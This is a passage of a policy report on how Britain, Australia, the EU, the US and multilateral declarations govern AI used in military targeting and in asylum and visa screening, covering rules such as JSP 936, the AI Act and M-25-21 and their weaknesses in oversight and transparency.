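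The British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936. It is a directive to the ministry's staff and forces, not legislation, and a senior official owns it, so the ministry can revise it without a vote in Parliament. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, but by early December 2026 no version later than that of November 2024 was publicly known. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice. The cover note weakens even the compulsory steps by calling the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and telling organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will.

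Projects must follow five principles. Under "human-centricity", staff assess a system's effects on everyone involved, including civilians and the targets of military action. "Responsibility" means establishing who answers for the results and how people control the system, and "understanding" means that those people know enough about the system to control it. The last two principles require staff to reduce unexpected bias and harm, and to show that the system is reliable and secure.

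### What "context-appropriate human involvement" requires

The UK Ministry of Defence aims for meaningful human control, which it says people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase from its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). A member of the House of Lords soon asked whether the ministry would explain the phrase so that officers had practical guidance, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). JSP 936 still sets no minimum level of involvement, but it requires each project to state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible for every agreed context of use. If the context changes, staff must re-examine the arrangement.

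This improves on the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an inspector could compare the written statement with what officers do. But the human involvement can come at any stage from design to use, so the drone that hunts rocket launchers in a jammed valley might comply if people had limited its area, flight time and type of target beforehand. The ministry also declines to list forbidden systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and thinks any concept could probably be made to comply.

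### The lorry program in the British process

Britain's Ministry of Defence is building the Digital Targeting Web, which is similar to the program that put the vegetable lorry at the top of its list, but on a larger scale. Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write Britain's 2025 defence review, told MPs that it would support decisions by ranking targets and allocating them to weapons, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026).

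The Army's project team must seek legal advice at the start and carry out an ethical risk assessment. If the risk is medium or high, the project's head must also inform the Army's responsible AI senior officer (RAISO), a post every major defence organisation must have. The RAISO ensures that the Army has working checks and clear lines of responsibility, but does not test or certify the program.

The team then rates the risk by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who approves the project. A critical or severe risk goes to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or "by exception" to ministers. A major risk goes to a body such as the ministry's investment committee. The Army can approve moderate and minor risks itself.

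The rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. The team might count the officer's approval as a safeguard against mistaken identifications and lower the rating from severe to moderate. No minister or senior civil servant would then have to see the project, even though someone needed to examine the officer's ability to catch mistakes. JSP 936 singles out AI used in lethal or destructive attacks for "special attention", but referral to the ministry's AI policy unit also depends on the level of risk.

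The next stage is testing, for which the team must define the conditions in which the program works, so a model trained on forests should not be given to a desert unit without further tests. The team must also keep separate data for checking the finished model, analyse which tasks fall to people and which to software, and set performance targets. Where software replaces human work, the team must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. As with Senator Slotkin's error-rate rule, a comparison with human analysts would be of little use unless testers counted missed launchers and misidentified lorries separately.

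Two further steps, which are recommended but not required, would probably have helped the lorry driver most. The first is for the team to identify other sources of information, to show how far the program's advice influences the officer. The second is for an expert to make additional checks when AI supports a risky decision.

Once the program is in service, staff must monitor its performance and stop using it if it behaves unacceptably. The Army's executive board must send the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. JSP 936 doesn't specifically require the Army to record how long officers looked at each target or how often they rejected one, so the evidence might not include either.

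The only penalty the directive sets for a breach is halting the system. English courts can sometimes hold a public body to its published policy, which gives outsiders a legal argument they would mostly lack in the United States. But judges give ministries wide latitude in military operations, and a claimant would still need the relevant documents.

### Which documents an outsider could get

| Document | What it would show about the lorry program | Access for an outsider |
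|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 | The steps the Army had to follow | Published, without its references to internal policies |
| JSP 936, Part 2 | How the team should assess ethical risk | Not public |
| Risk assessment and approval | The rating, the reasons and who accepted the risk | On request, but refusal is likely |
| Legal advice and any weapons review | Whether lawyers saw a problem | Very unlikely |
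| Test results | Error rates and the conditions tested | Very unlikely |
| The Army's yearly assurance statement | Whether the Army says it complied | A summary covering all defence organisations |
| Ethics panel minutes | General advice, not the approval of a strike tool | Some published |

*Supporting Resources*, a page for teams that develop AI with the ministry, confirms that Part 2 is not available to the public. Anyone can make a freedom-of-information request for the other papers, but officials can refuse if disclosure would harm defence or reveal legal advice. They must usually weigh the public interest first, and the information regulator can review a refusal. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, has published a list of 26 British military AI programmes. The ministry refused to give the group any details of three programmes run by the Royal Air Force: Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

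One request did produce a useful answer about compliance. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires staff to label documents made with AI, but exempts common office software where the risk is low, so the lack of a central record is not itself a breach. Without one, however, the ministry would have trouble showing that staff apply the label when they should.

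### What Parliament and the ministry found

In December 2023, before JSP 936 existed, a House of Lords committee examining AI in weapons concluded that the government's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" "has not lived up to reality", according to Wired-Gov's *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*. In the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers declined to adopt the official definition of autonomous weapons that the committee had wanted. The House of Commons Defence Committee later held its own inquiry, which focused more on whether Britain had the skills and organisation to use military AI than on whether anyone was breaking the rules.

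The UK Ministry of Defence's own report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), is the fullest public account of compliance. It summarises the first assurance statements and reports that 17 organisations, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office, had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). It describes responsible AI in the ministry as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but all the statements listed a shortage of qualified staff as the main difficulty.

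That is fairly candid for a government report, but the report does not name any system that failed a review or give the number of projects at each level of risk. It ends with a commitment to act on "the report's recommendations", although the published text contains no list of them. Its claim that governance matches the level of AI activity is based on the organisations' own accounts of themselves.

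An outside analysis of JSP 936 by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty, including how much evidence is enough and how people interact with the software. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that they consider the directive a good foundation that still needs better methods and guidance. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If that is right, the failure also undermines the duty to monitor AI in service, because staff could track the program's speed and confidence scores without learning that it had killed a civilian.

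Ministers' answers in Parliament have added little. In January 2026 an MP asked what assessment the ministry's AI policy unit had made of AI in targeting. In the reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), the minister repeated that people must be involved and remain responsible, but described no assessment.

Some checks may be getting weaker. The UK Ministry of Defence had an ethics panel that included outside critics. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show Army staff presenting their work on JSP 936 to the panel. Drone Wars UK says the ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". It also reports that ministers exempted a new £100 million taskforce on rapid AI development from standard financial and procedural controls. Those exemptions do not necessarily extend to JSP 936, but they show how a government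 could speed up a project without rewriting its AI policy.

The policy may also change. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were reconsidering whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but suggested there could be exceptions (*Lethal strikes without human approval*, 2026). Britain then changed its prime minister and had two new defence secretaries in succession by September, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that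 the new government has "doubled down" on its AI ambitions.

### Australia's accountable officers

The Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. The document is much shorter than JSP 936 and covers AI from research to retirement. It applies to the department, the armed forces, the submarine agency and two intelligence organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence, follows its own framework. The document is policy, not legislation, and the department says it will be updated as technology and government policy change.

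Australia's defence rules require AI to be lawful, to follow a set of principles similar to Britain's, and to have controls proportionate to its risk. They are clearer than Britain's about who is accountable. Each system has an "Accountable Officer", who must document and accept its risks, limits and controls. When accountability moves to a new officer, for example because the system has passed from the buyers to a fighting unit, the department must record the transfer. An officer can delegate tasks but remains accountable for them.

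An inspector investigating the lorry strike could therefore start with one named officer. But the policy gives that officer much less direction, with no scale for rating risk, no category of project that must go to a minister and no yearly assurance statement. The Accountable Officer also ensures that the "control model" is appropriate. The policy's examples range from a person in the loop to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", a term it does not explain.

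Australia must review new weapons under Article 36. The policy tells staff to get legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop or buy AI "in a weapon system", and the lawyers then decide whether and when a review is needed. The program that ranks lorries at headquarters is not obviously part of a weapon system, so staff might not ask for advice. The policy allows for reviews throughout a system's life, but it does not require one for a new version of the model or require the department to publish the results.

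The policy lists several outside overseers, including parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, who reports to Parliament on the department's performance. A parliamentary committee considered AI and autonomous weapons when it examined the department's 2022–23 annual report, and in 2024 the inspector-general for intelligence opened a preliminary inquiry into the agencies' use of AI. Both predate the policy, so they cannot show whether the department complies with it.

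Critics disagree about what is wrong with Australia's approach to defence AI. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* calls for Australia to rule out automating certain decisions. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* raises the concern that the duties of traceability and accountability will be hard to apply to modern electronic-warfare systems.

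### Acting on an ally's targets

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes an Australian commander who receives a target from an ally's AI model and asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The target comes with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer.

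An Australian commander is legally bound by Australia's obligations and must verify a target even if an ally recommends it. But The Cove argues that, in practice, Australian commanders follow whatever standard the ally built into the tool, because published Australian doctrine sets no standard for AI-derived targets. If the tool is American software that runs at a headquarters, Directive 3000.09 does not cover it either.

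When British forces use foreign AI or related data, the RAISO "must satisfy themselves" that it meets British policy, which includes providing an ethics assurance statement. JSP 936 counts the outputs of AI among the things allies may share, so this rule probably covers a list of targets as well as the software that produced it. Nobody could make that assessment in ninety seconds, so the RAISO would have to make it months earlier, with whatever information the ally was willing to provide. JSP 936 does not specify how much information is enough, and Britain may have little power to insist. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that American defence technology is the most advanced but that using it means giving up some British sovereignty.

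According to Drone Wars UK, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the school strike in Minab told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, and that some had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. If people inside the command misunderstood what Maven checked, a British officer who saw only its recommendations would be even more likely to do so. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This may be an improvement, but any assessment of Maven that an ally made before the change would now be out of date.

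NATO has bought Maven too. NATO's six principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They are political commitments, not treaty obligations, and they don't bind Australia, which is not a member. They also don't settle whose standard applies to a shared target or require allies to give each other access to their software. NATO or individual countries can carry out the checks, so the country that built a tool may be the only one to have tested it.

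A common certificate could help if it came with test results that allies could read. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard in 2024. In October 2026, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The government mentioned work on NATO's "approach" but did not mention a certificate (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

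The Cove proposes procedures that units could try in the meantime. Operators would read out the model's name, its confidence score and the origin of its data. They would flag any target that came from an ally or a recently updated model. A flag would add paperwork and a later review but would not stop the strike. Riskier targets would need a second officer's approval, and the legal officer would work through five set questions.

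The first of those questions, whether the target is lawful on the evidence Australia itself holds, independent of the AI, is the most useful. That evidence would give the commander something to check the advice against, as the West Point cadets had with the aircraft in front of them. But at 2.47 a.m. Australia may have no such evidence unless its analysts looked at the target earlier in the night. The article reminds its readers that they can refuse, though the ally might then carry out the strike itself.

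## AI in migration and asylum screening

Interior ministries, immigration services and border agencies decide who may enter a country or receive asylum. Armed forces seldom do, but defence and intelligence bodies often supply some of the evidence. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does most of this work. Its Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks people at the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports them, and Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides many asylum claims. Since 2018 intelligence agencies have helped check travellers against classified records through the National Vetting Center, and the Pentagon shares fingerprints that soldiers collected abroad. In the European Union (EU), national authorities decide asylum claims, while the border agency Frontex watches the Mediterranean with drones. Britain's interior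 ministry, the Home Office, decides asylum claims, but the armed forces led the response to small boats in the Channel for much of 2022.

Unlike the family of the man in the vegetable lorry, a refused asylum seeker receives a written decision and usually has a right to appeal against it. But applicants can hardly complain about faulty software if nobody tells them that an official used it.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

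The EU has the strictest rules on paper. Its 2024 AI Act applies directly in every member state, and amending it normally requires the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can adjust the list of high-risk uses unless either the Parliament or the governments collectively object.

Four entries on the list concern migration: lie detectors and similar tools, systems that assess the risk a person poses, systems that help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and systems that detect or identify people in border control. The table gives examples from the AI Act Service Desk's official guidance, *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

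| Software | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Voice analysis that gives an officer a credibility indicator | High-risk |
| Ranking of visa applicants by predicted risk of overstaying | High-risk |
| Speech analysis that suggests an asylum seeker's country of origin | High-risk |
| Surveillance tower that detects people and alerts a patrol | High-risk |
| Neutral summary of an asylum interview | On the list, but exempt as a "preparatory" task |
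| Forecast of migration flows that identifies nobody | Not on the list |
| Detection of people in distress at sea, used only for rescue | Not on the list |

The EU AI Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, but not at borders. The Act therefore allows AI lie detectors at borders if other laws also permit them.

The exemption for summaries is the most questionable. According to the guidance, a tool loses the exemption if it adds things the applicant did not say, judges credibility or links the applicant's statements to the law. It is unclear whether this covers a language model that adds a detail by mistake. A summary can also be neutral in tone but leave out an event on which the whole claim depends, such as a beating. The tool's maker initially decides whether it qualifies for the exemption. The classification rules may still change, since the European Commission's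 *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) were not final in May.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

Makers of high-risk software must test and document it, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. For most migration tools, they certify their own compliance. The authority that uses the software has separate duties, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend the system if normal use appears to endanger people's safety or rights. It must also tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to decide their case. The authority has to keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. An asylum appeal can take longer than six months, so an authority that kept logs only for the minimum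 period might have deleted them before a judge asked for them.

People harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, though other laws can restrict this right. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the provision. An applicant whose caseworker relied on an exempt summary tool would get neither the notice nor the explanation.

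Authorities must register their high-risk systems, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49* puts the entries on migration in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries for migration tools whose makers claimed an exemption go there too. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that the makers of migration systems also don't have to submit the instructions for use. There is a case for some secrecy, because people smugglers could learn how to avoid a high risk score. But a public list of names and purposes, like the one DHS already publishes, would reveal very little about how the scoring worked.

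The national authorities with access must be data-protection regulators or bodies with similar independence. They can demand technical documents, training and test data and, in some cases, source code. These powers allow stronger verification than anything in Directive 3000.09. Penalties are less certain, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. For AI in the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and asylum seekers' fingerprints, the deadline is 31 December 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline*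 (2026). The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. These are fair reasons to postpone the testing rules but poor reasons to postpone the notice to applicants, because an official does not need a technical standard to tell someone that AI helped to decide their case.

In the meantime, applicants depend on older laws, which have had some effect. In 2023, Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the asylum office had acted unlawfully when it analysed an Afghan woman's phone at registration without first considering less intrusive ways to establish her identity. In 2024, Greece's data-protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance systems at reception centres, one of which included software for analysing behaviour.

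### Britain's asylum tools

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Home Office has piloted two tools for asylum caseworkers under its own policies, which it can change without asking Parliament. One uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other searches official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. The table gives the design and main results of the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

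| | Interview summaries | Country-information search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes, or 32% of transcript review | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

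Technical specialists read every AI-generated interview summary before caseworkers received it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool, but this comparison excluded the faulty summaries that specialists had already removed. If specialists kept checking every summary against the transcript, the checks could use up much of the 23 minutes saved.

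The pilot had other weaknesses. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than a representative sample. There were too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker who doubted one had to search for it. About a quarter of the 26 people who answered the survey were not fully confident in the summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that errors are more likely when the person interviewed does not speak English as a first language.

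The Home Office promises that caseworkers will make the decisions. In the written answer *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister told an MP that the summary tool cannot be used to decide a claim. This is true in that the tool cannot grant or refuse a claim, but it saves time that caseworkers would otherwise have spent on the applicant's own account. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence because people who defer to a machine may not notice. The search tool has a better safeguard, since caseworkers must open the full country note before relying on it. According to Open Rights Group, all asylum decision-makers can now use the search tool.

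SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants when caseworkers use the tools in their cases. The Home Office also refused to give the campaign group Foxglove its assessment of how the summary tool might affect different groups, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Applicants can request their personal data, which should include any summary of their interview, but the Home Office can withhold data if disclosure would harm immigration control. Applicants can also complain to the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator.

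A refused applicant can usually appeal to an independent tribunal that considers the evidence afresh. The tribunal may correct a decision based on a bad summary without anyone realising that the summary caused the error. That would help the applicant, but the Home Office would not learn that its software had produced a bad summary.

A legal opinion written for Open Rights Group suggests a more direct challenge. According to the immigration-law service EIN, it argues that both tools do more than organise existing evidence because they create new text for caseworkers to consider. No successful challenge on this ground was publicly known by early December 2026. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) also recommends that the Home Office publish its findings, have outsiders review them and give caseworkers full guidance.

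### The visa tool that the Home Office withdrew

A challenge to an earlier Home Office tool did change practice. From 2015 the department used software to sort visa applications into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them. Those refusals could count as evidence that a nationality was risky, which kept later applicants of that nationality in the red group.

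Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court, arguing that the tool was discriminatory. In August 2020, before the hearing, the department agreed to stop using it and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations. Because the case never reached judgment, it set no precedent. The tool was a fairly simple scoring system, not a language model.

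The campaigners who challenged the visa tool knew that it existed and roughly how it worked, because the government's own borders inspector had described it publicly years earlier. Today's asylum applicants lack that advantage. Someone who had only a visa refusal letter would probably not have known that there was a red group.

### What American agencies must publish

The main American rule for civilian AI is the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It is an instruction to agencies, so the budget office can replace it without a vote in Congress. Its safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as rights or safety. AI used in risk assessments of foreign nationals for immigration, asylum, detention or travel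 is presumed to be high-impact.

Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. They must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. People affected must have access to human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

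Most civilian agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI. The DHS inventory of January 2026 listed 51 active high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Officials had decided that another 46 uses were not high-impact, although M-25-21 presumed they were. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that CBP and ICE accounted for more than half of the department's uses and that ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year.

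This classification matters for the Consular Consolidated Database, which USCIS officers use to screen visa applications. The tool includes facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS first rated it high-impact but downgraded it in July 2026, saying it was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

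The tool might match a woman's photograph to an old application under another name. An officer who compares the two faces and thinks they look alike could then refuse her application for fraud. Formally, the refusal would be based on the officer's judgment, but the officer would not have seen the second photograph without the software and would have had reason to expect a match. Because the tool is no longer rated high-impact, M-25-21 does not require DHS to test it, assess its effects or offer a way to contest the result.

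M-25-21 allows a high-impact rating even when a person oversees the decision, so the officer's presence does not by itself justify the downgrade. Under earlier rules, DHS also classified some tools as having no impact on rights because a person checked the output, according to Just Security.

The woman could learn from the inventory that the tool exists, but not that an officer used it in her case. M-25-21 does not require agencies to notify individuals. She might still find out, because USCIS regulations generally require officers to disclose unfavourable information that an applicant does not know about and let the applicant respond before they refuse the application. She could then show that the photographs are of two different people, even if she never learned how often the software makes this mistake.

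Other remedies depend on where a person applies. Asylum seekers in the United States can usually take their case to an immigration judge and later to a federal appeals court, but American courts rarely review a consul's refusal of a visa abroad. The United States has no general data-protection authority, and its main federal privacy law mostly protects citizens and permanent residents. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so nobody can sue simply because an agency skipped a test.

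The inventory is also less reliable than it should be. In January ICE was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints, but had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process. The July update, published three months after the compliance deadline, showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted information about its safeguards, even though M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision.

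ICE has also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE gave no public reason, so the retirement is not evidence that criticism or a legal challenge worked.

### When the same tool serves national security

If a border agency and an intelligence service buy the same program for scoring visa applicants' security risk, different rules apply to each agency's copy.

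| | Border agency's copy | Copy used only for national security |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act duties from December 2027, a non-public register entry and an independent regulator | No duties or registration under the AI Act |
| Britain | Freedom-of-information and personal-data requests, with exceptions | Intelligence agencies are outside freedom-of-information law, and ministers can certify exemptions from data-protection law |
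| United States | Inventory entry, and M-25-21 safeguards if high-impact | No inventory entry or M-25-21 safeguards |

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An explanatory recital, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, extends the exemption to systems originally sold for civilian use. The word "exclusively" prevents a border agency from escaping the Act merely by sharing its software with an intelligence service. But the service could run its own copy and send the agency only a warning that an applicant is dangerous. The agency might then argue that it had not used an AI system itself.

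EU asylum law would still limit what the agency could do with the warning. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Hungarian case that member states may not require asylum authorities to rely systematically on unexplained opinions from security bodies. The person concerned must also be told at least the substance of the reasons. The ruling prevents the asylum authority from treating a bare warning as conclusive, although it does not give a judge the program's error rate.

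The United States originally had a sensible reason for separating civilian from national security AI rules. OMB (2024), the budget office's comments on its earlier civilian rules, noted that a separate presidential memorandum would cover national security systems. Trump later repealed that memorandum, NSM-25, including its bar on AI making final asylum decisions, and the government has since published no comparable safeguards for these systems. A statute limits which systems officials can label as national security systems, but its definition is broad.

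The label could also affect the woman whose photograph the software matched to someone else's. USCIS officers can generally withhold classified information from an applicant. If the second photograph came from a classified database, she might learn only that the government had a security concern about her, so she would have no reason to send proof that she was a different person.

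## Voluntary declarations between states

National rules bind only the country that adopts them, so a government that limits its own military AI gets no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Governments have tried to provide that assurance through joint declarations, which are easy to endorse because they create no legal duties. The United States led much of this work until 2024 but has since mostly stopped.

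### The US Political Declaration

The State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and released a revised version that November. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the revised text paragraph by paragraph and state that the declaration adds nothing to a country's obligations under international law. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the declaration.

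The declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take, including defining what each system is for, testing it throughout its life, training its users to resist automation bias and being able to switch it off if it goes wrong. The measures apply to all "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks take to include decision-support systems and even payroll software. On that reading, the measures would cover the program that put the vegetable lorry at the top of its list.

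Under the declaration, senior officials should also oversee "high-consequence applications", whether or not these are weapons, which is broader than Directive 3000.09. But Steene and Jenks cite the directive's reviews as an example of such oversight, so the Pentagon could claim to follow the measure without ever reviewing the lorry program.

The declaration says states should make their development methods and data open to audit, but only by their own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that the measure is not meant to give outsiders access. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but the declaration sets no deadline, format or recipient for releasing this information. A state that releases nothing faces no penalty, and it can withdraw its endorsement at any time.

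Support grew quickly at first. The United States announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 47 by the middle of the month. The U.S. State Department (2023) listed Germany, Türkiye and Britain among them. It also listed San Marino and Malawi, which have little military AI to restrain. China and Russia did not join. By March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The two-day meeting that month drew 161 participants from 60 countries. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to share the chairs of three planned working groups. It is unclear what the groups have produced.

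In 2023 the Pentagon's news service said the United States was "leading global efforts" to build norms for military AI (Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). President Trump's administration is not known to have withdrawn the US endorsement of the declaration, but there is little sign that it still promotes it. Its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, dropped President Biden's instruction that American forces follow the declaration. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that Trump has "torpedoed" the international dialogue that Biden's administration led.

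### Three summits, three texts

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which also include companies, academics and campaigners. Governments at the first summit, in The Hague, endorsed a 25-point Call to Action, under which humans should "remain responsible and accountable for decisions", according to Courthouse News. Much of the rest is about continuing the discussion. REAIM (2023) invites the private sector and civil society to contribute, for example, and acknowledges that countries will use military AI in different ways. Critics quoted in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* complained that the text avoided difficult subjects such as AI-guided drones.

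The Blueprint for Action, adopted in Seoul in 2024, was more specific. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, singled out its passages on legal reviews, data governance and human control of nuclear weapons.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. The Dutch government's *REAIM 2023* (2023) counted 80 government representatives at The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 endorsing states, though news reports put the number at 60 or more. For Seoul, Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* gives the attendance, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the number of supporters. The later figure for A Coruña comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

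| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Governments endorsing | 57 to just over 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The A Coruña text, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), is the most useful of the three for anyone investigating a strike. It recommends that states keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and consider clear procedures for investigations afterwards. It also says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should take account of training and fatigue. An army that followed this advice would have had to consider whether an officer could properly judge sixty targets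 in half an hour. It would also have kept some of the records that the inspector in the lorry case needed.

But the army would not have had to show those records to anyone abroad. The text provides only for voluntary steps between states to build confidence, such as sharing national policies and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". States might also explore visits to each other's centres of excellence and consider ways to communicate in a crisis. They do not have to report whether they have done any of this.

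### Why governments stayed out in 2026

The 2026 REAIM summit text from A Coruña was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Russia and Israel did not endorse it either. Israel's absence was less surprising because it had also declined to endorse the 2023 text, according to Ynetnews. Britain, France and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the 2026 text.

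*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports several delegates as saying that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The list of endorsers fits this explanation. Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, endorsed the US declaration in 2023 but are not on the Spanish list. However, neither is known to have given this uncertainty as its reason.

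The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to follow them. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, offered nearly the opposite explanation for China's decision not to join. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and worried that the rules would preserve the lead of countries that had moved first. The complaint about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of the 2023 text, which was vaguer. Jin argued more convincingly that military AI is so secret that neither Washington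 nor Beijing could tell whether the other was cheating, which gives both a reason not to commit.

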